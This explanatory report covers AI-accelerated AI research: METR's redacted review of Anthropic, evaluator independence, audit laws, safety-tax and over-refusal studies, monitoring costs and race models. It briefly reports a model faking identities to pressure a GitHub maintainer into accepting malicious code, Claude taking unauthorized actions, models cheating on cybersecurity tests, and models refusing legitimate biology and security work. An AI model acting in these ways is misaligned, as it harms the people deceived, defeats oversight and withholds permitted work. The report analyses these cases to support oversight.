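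In informal polls on Slack, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence, since staff voted with emoji reactions. The figure does not contradict a twofold speed-up, however. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, in a simple model:

1. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double (½ + 3 × ½ = 2).
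2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour when computing stays the same.
3. Tripling the output then takes nine times the labour.

Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold increase, perhaps tenfold by now, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in this assessment. The estimate roughly agrees with the polls, but this is weak support because both numbers are so uncertain.

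METR cautioned that the acceleration it found on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, may not extend to messier work. It also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. METR did not find AI making highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

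Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold depends on which baseline is used. Cotra reads the assessment as showing that it has, while Anthropic stated only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in the filing for its stock market listing. The company's policy compares current progress with the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, but METR used the average rate over a particular 19 months. METR warns that this period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If so, the ratio measured against the policy's baseline is lower than 1.9.

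As part of this work, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This division is one of three things Anthropic itself has said the public should be able to track. An evaluator whose access depends on the developer's consent can lose a line of inquiry this way, and METR could only disclose that this had happened.

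### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended significantly on it. METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe. Cotra adds that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI, so readers can check the arithmetic behind the 1.9 but not the reasoning behind the 80%.

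The terms of METR's reviews in 2026 varied, and so did what Anthropic did with them.

| METR's review | Evidence it used | Anthropic's control over publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | Supplementary document, survey questions, written answers | Veto and redaction | None |
| August report, misalignment | The internal version of the report only | Veto and redaction | None |
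| Acceleration at Anthropic | Internal measurements and about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the key evidence |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), in the second row, is a lighter review that METR agreed to before Anthropic gave it wider access. Anthropic could have blocked the first two reviews but redacted neither. It redacted heavily only where METR had seen a great deal. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, because a review needs none if the evaluator saw nothing secret.

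METR has accepted some redactions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it read the unredacted text, including five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its own report, and judged the redactions reasonable. METR could therefore tell readers that they were missing nothing essential, but in November it had to tell them that essential information was missing.

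Anthropic said the November redactions were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is also a safety argument, because if self-improvement is dangerous, publishing ways to speed it up would spread the danger. Secrets can also leak from an evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and probed its public systems in May, once trying to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but considered both incidents near-misses.

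The other reading is that the public can no longer judge a claim that matters greatly to it. Anthropic decides what counts as a secret, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR notes that readers now have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy safety practices that work, scientists with different incentives could join the discussion, and readers could tell whether an evaluator was competent or just friendly to the developer.

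METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them. This strengthens the case for disclosure, because readers can take an evaluator's word for a clear measurement, but when the evidence is ambiguous they also need other experts to judge it. A company could publish its rate of algorithmic progress, at least as a range, and still keep its training techniques secret, since a description of a technique would help a rival far more than the rate would.

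Someone else could also read the unredacted assessment in confidence. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any assessment at all, and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress would not need the company's permission and could keep operating if it lost access.

### Government testers and rival developers

The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded part of the British government's science and technology department. It can draw on the state's knowledge of cyberattacks and biological weapons, which a non-profit cannot easily match. It and its American counterpart jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. But the institute relies on companies agreeing to give it access, and it has no power to stop a release. The government also has its own interests. When it changed the institute's name from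 "Safety" to "Security" in 2025, it directed the institute's work more firmly towards national security and crime.

Official testers can make mistakes too. In one of the institute's tests in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub into accepting malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny. A tester that gives a powerful model tools and internet access needs the same containment it expects of a developer.

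Companies can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each relaxed some of the outer safeguards on their public models so that the other could run its own safety evaluations, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more errors.

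A rival company has the expertise and equipment to run these evaluations, and its tests may find problems that the developer's tests were not designed to detect. It also has an incentive to make its competitor look bad, and an incentive to be lenient because the competitor is testing its models in return. Publishing both sets of results discourages unfair criticism more than it discourages leniency. The exchange covered only models that were already public. Neither company examined how the other trains its models, and it is hard to imagine either allowing it, since even a non-profit with no models to sell could not publish most of what it saw.

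### Whether staff can speak to an evaluator

An evaluator examining a research process depends on what employees are willing to say. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

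The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company can have good reason to punish a leak, but it can also call an unwelcome conversation a leak. Either way, employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs, without knowing exactly what they did, will probably tell an evaluator less. Written rules on what staff may share, agreed with the evaluator before the work starts, would protect both the company's secrets and the people who answer questions.

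The law only partly protects these employees. California's SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff responsible for handling critical safety risks who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

### What the law asks of outside evaluation

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that may pose systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. There are two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to appoint any. In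 that case, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The code is voluntary, and this commitment concerns models, so a signatory could have outsiders test every model it puts on the market without letting them see who approved the promotions that led to it.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, and to state in its report on a new model how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by stating that none were involved. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely.

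Anthropic says that it and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both supported giving evaluators access like that of employees. A company that makes such a pledge commits to having an evaluator but still chooses which one and on what terms.

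### Licensed auditors

Several proposals would remove some of those terms from the developer's control. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, would establish licensed "independent verification organizations" to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill's main merit is to create a market, so that verification becomes a profession with its own engineers and standards. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) reports that state legislatures are also studying the idea, most recently Virginia's.

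In the usual design, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed, the state sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private auditors to certify developers that meet them. The auditors compete for the work, and the developers pay them. The state can withdraw the licence of an auditor that is too lenient, and an auditor can refuse to certify a developer, so a bad finding would have a consequence. METR has no such licence and no certificate to withhold.

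AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would still pick their auditors. Auditors who compete for customers have an incentive to be lenient, and licensing them removes that incentive only if the state regularly checks their work. Financial regulation offers plenty of warnings, since companies choose and pay their accountants, and bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

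An experiment with pollution auditors suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how honestly they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories had hired their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Repeat inspections might work less well for AI, because judging a safety case is much harder than measuring smoke, but assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund would be just as feasible.

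AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. This gives the insurer a reason to study the risk, but only up to the policy's limit. If a developer has $1 billion of cover and causes $100 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss and has little reason to study how the other 99% might happen. Insurers also base prices on past losses, and there are none from runaway training loops.

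### Who would do the work

Langenbucher (2026) compares AI auditors with the gatekeepers of financial markets and divides them into established auditors, new entrants, and publicly accredited bodies. Anthropic works with an established auditor, the consultancy Accenture, and with two new entrants, METR and SecureBio. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the institute AVERI to press for outside audits of frontier models (Fortune, 2026). Independent assessment before release is still uncommon, especially outside the major US companies, according to Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing*, a summary of a paper on the subject.

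Outside evaluation can be done by a fairly small staff. METR's assessment of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five developers would take around 550 person-weeks a year, which a staff of twelve could manage. Even a staff of sixty would be small compared with the companies it examined.

Few people outside AI developers understand frontier training well enough to notice a misleading measurement. Under the EU code, a shortage of such people can release a company from its commitment to outside testing. The shortage also leaves the few existing evaluators with more work than they can do thoroughly, and nobody to check that work.

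AI developers and outside evaluators compete to hire the same people. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that member's work. A rule barring evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after examining it would reduce such conflicts, but it would make the profession less attractive to the people it most needs.

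## What safety measures cost in capability, time and computing

Safety training can lower a model's performance on ordinary tasks, reviews and pauses lengthen development, and monitoring and testing take computing and staff away from other work. "Safety tax" (or "alignment tax") can refer to any of these effects, but most papers use it only for lost performance. The effects have no common unit, and a developer can often reduce one by accepting more of another.

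### Measuring lost performance

To measure the performance cost, researchers give a model the same capability tests before and after safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on reasoning as

T(θ; θ₀) = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

Here θ₀ is the model's weights before safety training, θ is the weights afterwards, and J is the average score on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. If the score falls from 60% to 57%, the tax is 3 points. If it rises from 60% to 62%, the tax is zero, because the formula sets negative values to zero. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain difference instead, so a gain appears as a negative tax.

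Some definitions of the safety tax assume that safety training reduces capability. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, define it as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause. They trace the idea to image classifiers, which became less accurate when researchers trained them to resist manipulated pictures. Ulurmak and Kurban argue for measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss, and the newer experiments support them.

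### A large loss in 2025

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. All three started as the same Qwen model and then learned to reason at length before answering. This made them better at mathematics and science but less safe. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning that a DeepSeek model wrote. These are the results for one of the three, s1.1-32B:

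| Version | Harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions | Average reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| Or SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal removed almost all the harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the original Qwen model. SafeChain lowered the average reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. Some of the 7-point loss may be chance, because one of the three reasoning benchmarks is a mathematics contest with 30 questions, and three extra wrong answers on it account for almost half the average loss.

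A safety measure can also reduce a model's capability without making it safer. SafeChain cut LIMO-32B's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while the model's share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between reasoning and safety seemed unavoidable in a pipeline that trains for reasoning first and safety second. But they used a simplified pipeline, with little safety data and nothing to protect reasoning during safety training.

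### Smaller losses in newer work

Sun, Liu and colleagues trained models on safety and reasoning tasks together, using reinforcement learning. Each update combines a safety gradient g_s and a reasoning gradient g_r, which give the directions of change for the two objectives. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, the method replaces the safety gradient with

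g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

The correction removes the part of the safety update that would undo reasoning and keeps the rest. For example, if the safety gradient g_s is (1, −1) and the reasoning gradient g_r is (0, 1), the corrected safety gradient is (1, 0). The correction is exact only for very small steps, so some loss of reasoning ability can still build up over a long run.

| Model | Capability before | Capability after | Tax by the formula |
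|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.94 | 47.39 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | 0.68 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 86.63 | 85.29 | 1.34 |

The first three rows average five benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and the last uses one knowledge benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average benchmark score fell by only 0.68 points. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, but smaller gains on three of the other tests offset a little under half of that drop in the average. For a model that will write its successor's training code, the drop in coding matters more than a slightly better score on general knowledge.

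Adding safety data to pretraining lowered the average scores of Tice and colleagues' models by only two to four points, but the loss was again uneven. When they added the documents throughout pretraining, scores fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on physical common sense, but stayed at 62% on following instructions. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, too many for them to repeat the runs with different random seeds, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

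### Why the results differ

The reasoning ability a model loses in safety training seems to depend heavily on the style of the safety data. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, s1.1-7B, on DirectRefusal, and its average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rewrote the same examples in its own words, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and the safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% for the original examples. Xie and colleagues think that text in an unfamiliar style pulls the model away from its own way of reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also reports a better balance between safety and reasoning when a model generates its own safety data. This approach suits a self-improving pipeline, where models already write much of the data, but a model's own data can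 also pass on its flaws.

The order of training also matters. Capability training can make a model forget its safeguards, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues describe the reverse, in which a later safety stage overwrites what earlier stages taught. Training on both at once should reduce this forgetting. When Sun, Liu and colleagues left the reasoning tasks out of the mix, their 7-billion-parameter model lost another 2.5 points on mathematics and 3.6 on LiveCodeBench. These losses are far smaller than those from DirectRefusal, so order alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the studies. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on answers it writes itself, which fits Xie and colleagues' explanation.

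Some of the measured loss may come from the benchmarks. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 57.4% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The test probably also penalised long or unusually formatted answers, since reasoning training is unlikely to have erased half of the model's knowledge. Safety training can change both the length and the format of answers.

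### Refusing harmless requests

Capability benchmarks contain few questions that a model has reason to refuse, so they do not measure over-refusal, in which a model declines legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model in *SAVeR²* refused 4.67% of such requests. Afterwards it refused 47.67%, or 22.33% if the training also included harmless requests. The safety scores published alongside the 0.68-point capability loss match those of the version trained without harmless requests, so the model that lost almost no capability appears to be the one that refused nearly half of these requests.

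In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues measure the capability lost to safety training by counting how often models refuse survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive topics such as religious tolerance and 12.4% of benign ones, a difference of 11.5 points. For one 32-billion-parameter model, refusals of the sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 18.6% and then 35.7% over three stages of training. The answers it still gave became slightly more accurate, so a score that counted only answered questions would have shown an improvement.

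Over-refusal also affects scientific work. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 legitimate biology tasks and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often. Most refusals came from filters that the provider runs outside the model, so retraining the model would not prevent them. With GPT-5.5, a filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks and the model itself declined only 4%.

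More careful targeting could reduce this effect. *BioTIER* (2026) compared 52 models and found that a model can refuse more requests in high-risk areas of biology without refusing more in biology generally. But classifiers are imperfect, and a developer may deliberately set them to block too much. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model's cyber capabilities had increased, and accepted that its classifiers would still block some benign uses. It expected fewer such errors than with Fable 5 at launch.

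Over-refusal does more harm when an agent does the work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of all requests and 43.8% of those about making a system more secure. These rates are out of date because the models were all from 2024, but it is still true, as the paper points out, that a person can rephrase a refused request, while an agent may fail without anyone noticing. If each of 20 steps in a task has a 1% chance of a mistaken refusal that ends the task, about 18% of tasks will fail (1 − 0.99²⁰).

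### Computing and staff

Safety training can take little time and computing. Huang and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs for each run with s1.1-32B. Monitoring models uses computing for as long as they run. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing the monitored models used to produce output. Simple detectors check every token and send suspicious activity to automated investigators that need more computing.

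Securing the research environment also delayed OpenAI's research. Staff had to decide for each workload whether it could safely resume, and some workloads needed rebuilding first. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and that some stayed closed until people had reviewed them or updated the monitoring tools.

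The "Pacing model development" section of OpenAI's September report has the clearest figures. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing for Astra-class reinforcement learning went to testing new safety and security measures. After the further restrictions of 7 August, other models used most of the GPUs that Astra lost.

The total allocation fell by a little over 2%, based on OpenAI's percentages. If Astra had 100 units before those restrictions, it lost 59.2 units, and the other models gained 85% of that, or about 50 units. Since this was a 17.2% increase for the other models, they had about 293 units before. The total therefore fell from about 393 units to 384.

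The restriction left very little of OpenAI's computing hardware idle. How much it slowed research is harder to estimate, because researchers presumably moved to work they had considered less valuable. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* argues from the same figures that a restriction achieves little, even at a company that wanted it to work.

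### How a fixed delay grows as the loop speeds up

A human checkpoint adds time, and a review of the same length takes up a larger share of a shorter cycle. If training takes T days and the review takes r days, the review's share of the whole cycle is r / (T + r). The table assumes a five-day review.

| Length of training round | Review's share of the cycle | Rounds per year without review | Rounds per year with review |
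|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 8% | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 30 days | 14% | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| 10 days | 33% | 36.5 | 24.3 |
| 5 days | 50% | 73 | 36.5 |
| 2 days | 71% | 182.5 | 52.1 |

A five-day review after a 60-day training round takes up about 8% of the cycle, and few people would notice the delay. After a ten-day round, the same review takes up a third of the cycle, and reviewers would have to finish in about 20 hours to bring that back to 8%. However fast training becomes, a five-day review limits the pipeline to 73 rounds a year.

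A developer could avoid most of the delay by starting the next round while the review is under way. If a round takes ten days and a review takes five, each approval saves five days. If the reviewers reject the model, the developer loses no more time than if it had waited, but it has to discard five days of computing. Suppose reviewers reject one model in ten. Over ten rounds, the developer saves 45 of 150 days and wastes half a round of computing. These figures leave out the time to repair the rejected model, which is the same either way.

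The parallel review is clearly better on time and computing, but the pipeline spends half its time running on a model that nobody has approved. During those five days the model may write training data and change code, and rejecting it later does not undo this. If rounds took two days, the pipeline would train two more generations and half of a third before reviewers decided on the first model. Rejecting that model would mean discarding the later ones too, which would put pressure on reviewers to approve it.

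A safer compromise is to let the previous, approved model prepare the next round while people review its successor. Limited use of the new model can also give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how a small internal trial of a long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

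Parallel oversight also needs a safe default. OpenAI sends its most serious alerts to on-call staff while the flagged work continues, and expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If an unapproved model kept running during a five-day review, it would have 240 times as long to act as that limit allows.

### Safety work that makes a model more useful

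Some safety work makes a model more useful, by enough to outweigh the capability, time and computing it takes. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Much of that gain came from following instructions better, so the result supports the case for alignment training broadly more than for training models to refuse requests.

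The gains in *SAVeR²* are weaker evidence. The 14-billion-parameter model's average rose by 0.49 points, but it would have fallen slightly with one fewer correct answer on the 30-question mathematics contest, where each correct answer adds 0.67 points to the average.

In automated research, measures against cheating are the best candidates for safety measures that don't reduce real ability. In the cybersecurity tests by Kouremetis, cheating accounted for about 15 points of the models' pass rate. Training that stopped the cheating could remove those points, which would look like a large loss of capability even though the model had lost no real ability. Its results would be more useful to researchers because they could trust them.

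Monitoring can also save computing by catching bad runs. Suppose an unmonitored run uses 100 units of computing, and monitoring adds 20% but prevents every failure. Each useful run then takes 120 units with monitoring and an average of 100 / (1 − w) without it, where w is the share of unmonitored runs that fail. These are equal when w is one sixth, so monitoring would save computing overall if more than about 17% of runs would otherwise fail. Real monitoring misses some problems and repairs also use computing, so the true break-even point is higher.

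Waiting for a reviewer or isolating a model from the internet rarely makes the model better at its work. Developers already have a commercial reason to adopt safety measures that pay for themselves, so they are most likely to skip measures like these.

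## When the cost is worth paying

Measures such as a five-day review before each promotion or a pause in training delay development now and may prevent harm that has not yet happened. Developers, governments and campaigners disagree about when the delay is worth accepting.

### The test for a single developer

Suppose a measure costs C and lowers the probability of a loss L by Δp. Leaving rivals aside for the moment, the measure is worth paying for when

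Δp × L > C

If C is 1 and L is 1,000, cutting the chance of the loss by 0.1 percentage points covers the cost (0.001 × 1,000 = 1), and any larger cut yields a net gain. For example, it makes sense to spend $1 billion to remove slightly more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion.

People who accept this test can still disagree about every measure, because they put different numbers into it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group at an October 2026 event held by the safety non-profit FAR.AI. The group had to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. Its suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

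Conitzer thinks the members had different outcomes in mind. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI that still acts mainly through computers. Others pictured AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow, and still others pictured AI whose actions people could not understand at all. L differs enormously between these outcomes, and Conitzer doubts that anyone has thought much about which is likely.

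Δp is no easier to estimate. Detecting a fall in the disaster rate from 1% to 0.9% at two standard errors would take about 75,000 independent trials with the measure and as many without it. Developers therefore track substitutes such as refusal rates, but nobody knows how to convert a change in refusal rate into a change in the probability of catastrophe.

The cost and the loss also fall on different people. The developer bears most of C, although patients who wait longer for a drug discovered with AI bear some of it. Most of L would fall on people outside the company. If the developer would bear only 1% of the loss, its own L is 10 instead of 1,000, and it gains from a measure only if the measure cuts the risk by more than 10 percentage points. Any measure that cuts the risk by between 0.1 and 10 points would then be worth its cost to society but not to the developer. Liability rules and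 fines narrow this gap by making the developer bear more of the loss.

One objection is that a large enough L justifies any measure that cuts the risk at all. If L is a million, even a cut of 0.0002 percentage points would be worth a cost of 1, and no one could demonstrate an effect that small. But a developer can rank measures without settling on a value for L. If one measure costs 1 and cuts the risk by 0.2 points, and another costs 5 and cuts it by 0.5, the first cuts the risk twice as much per unit of cost, whatever L is. The developer needs L only to decide how far down the list to go.

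### When a rival keeps going

A developer that slows down may let a less careful competitor get ahead. If this raises the risk from the competitor by q, the test becomes

(Δp − q) × L > C

Suppose a measure cuts the developer's own risk by 0.5 percentage points, with C and L as before. Without a rival, the benefit is 5 and the cost is 1, so the measure is clearly worth it. If q is 0.45 points, the net cut is only 0.05 points and the benefit falls to 0.5, half the cost, so the measure is not worth it. It would be worth it if q were below 0.4 points.

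Much therefore depends on how much time a measure takes. Replaying a few hundred stored safety examples during training hardly changes who is ahead, so q is close to zero. For a review of fixed length, q will probably rise as the loop speeds up. The value of q can also be negative if competitors copy a measure once they see that it works.

Developers have a motive to overestimate q. A company that wants to skip a measure can claim that a competitor is reckless, and outsiders can rarely check. Two companies may each justify rushing by saying the other is less careful, but they can't both be right. Each may also be rushing to keep up with the other when both would gladly slow down.

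### A game between two parties

Conitzer, a game theorist, analyses this problem for the largest such decision, whether to start RSI when another company or country faces the same choice. Starting is worth 1 to the party that starts and nothing to the other. Each RSI process also causes expected damage of r, which both parties suffer equally. If the damage from two processes adds up, the first party's payoffs are as follows.

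| | Other party starts | Other party holds back |
|---|---|---|
| First party starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| First party holds back | −r | 0 |

Starting changes a party's payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other party does, so each party starts if r is below 1. But both would be better off if neither started once r is above ½, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between ½ and 1. Above 1, a party that starts loses more than it gains.

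Conitzer then considers the opposite extreme, in which a second process adds no risk. This would be true if RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which.

| Expected damage r | If the risks add up | If a second process adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | Both start, and each gains ½ | Both start, and each gains ¾ |
| ¾ | Both start, and each loses ½ | Both start, and each gains ¼ |
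| 3/2 | Neither starts | Either neither starts, or both start and each loses ½ |

The last cell contains two stable outcomes. If the other party holds back, holding back is best. If the other party has already started, the first party's choice no longer affects whether the disaster happens, so it may as well take the benefits. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other did not, but once one does, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark.

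In this situation, Δp from the earlier test is zero for a party that holds back alone. An agreement would help more here than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither side would want to break it as long as it expected the other to keep it. Conitzer suggests that the parties could end up in the bad outcome out of habit, because everyone has always pushed ahead with less dangerous AI.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between ⅔ and 1, and has two stable outcomes when r is between 1 and 2. When r is above 2, neither party starts.

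The outcome also depends on how each party values a rival's success. Conitzer sets this value at zero but notes that one could argue for a positive or negative number. A government that fears falling behind might set it at −¾. Then, even with r at only ¼ and risks that add up, both parties start RSI and each ends up with 1 − ¾ − ½ = −¼. Fear of the other side can turn a fairly safe technology into a Prisoner's Dilemma. The analysis also treats starting RSI as pressing a button, whereas actual developers are closing the loop gradually. Conitzer notes that defining a clear red line could make it a sharp decision.

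### How a race erodes safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a related problem in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). The teams in their model have already entered the race, and each decides how much safety to give up to win it.

Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival.

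With two teams that know each other's capability, the result takes three steps:

1. The leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − d.
2. Overtaking is worth about s − d to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The follower overtakes if the first is larger, which happens when s × e is greater than d.
3. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most d/e, or full safety if d is at least as large as e.

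With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%, and if e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be fully safe. Reducing enmity can therefore make people safer even without an agreement to slow down.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that additional teams can increase the danger, and that better information about capabilities can too, because a leader who can see a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. This seems to be a reason not to publish measures of AI progress, but the teams in their model cannot make agreements or prove how careful they are, and a real agreement would depend on both. In their model, each unit of safety also slows a team by the same amount, whereas some of the measures in the last section barely reduce capability.

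### Paying alone or only together

The case for a developer adopting a measure alone is strongest when it gives up little by doing so or when the danger to the developer itself is high. In Conitzer's game with additive risks and r = 3/2, self-interest alone is enough reason for a party to hold back, even if its rival does not. Developers already act alone on a small scale, as when OpenAI paused some of its training in July 2026 without waiting for other developers.

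Anthropic's reply concerns larger steps. According to The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control*, the company acknowledged in June that one laboratory could pause immediately, but argued that this would mainly change which company was in front. It also warned that poorly coordinated slowdowns could reduce safety if less cautious developers carried on. This argument about q is convincing for a year-long pause, but much weaker for a five-day review or any other measure that a company several months ahead could take without losing its lead.

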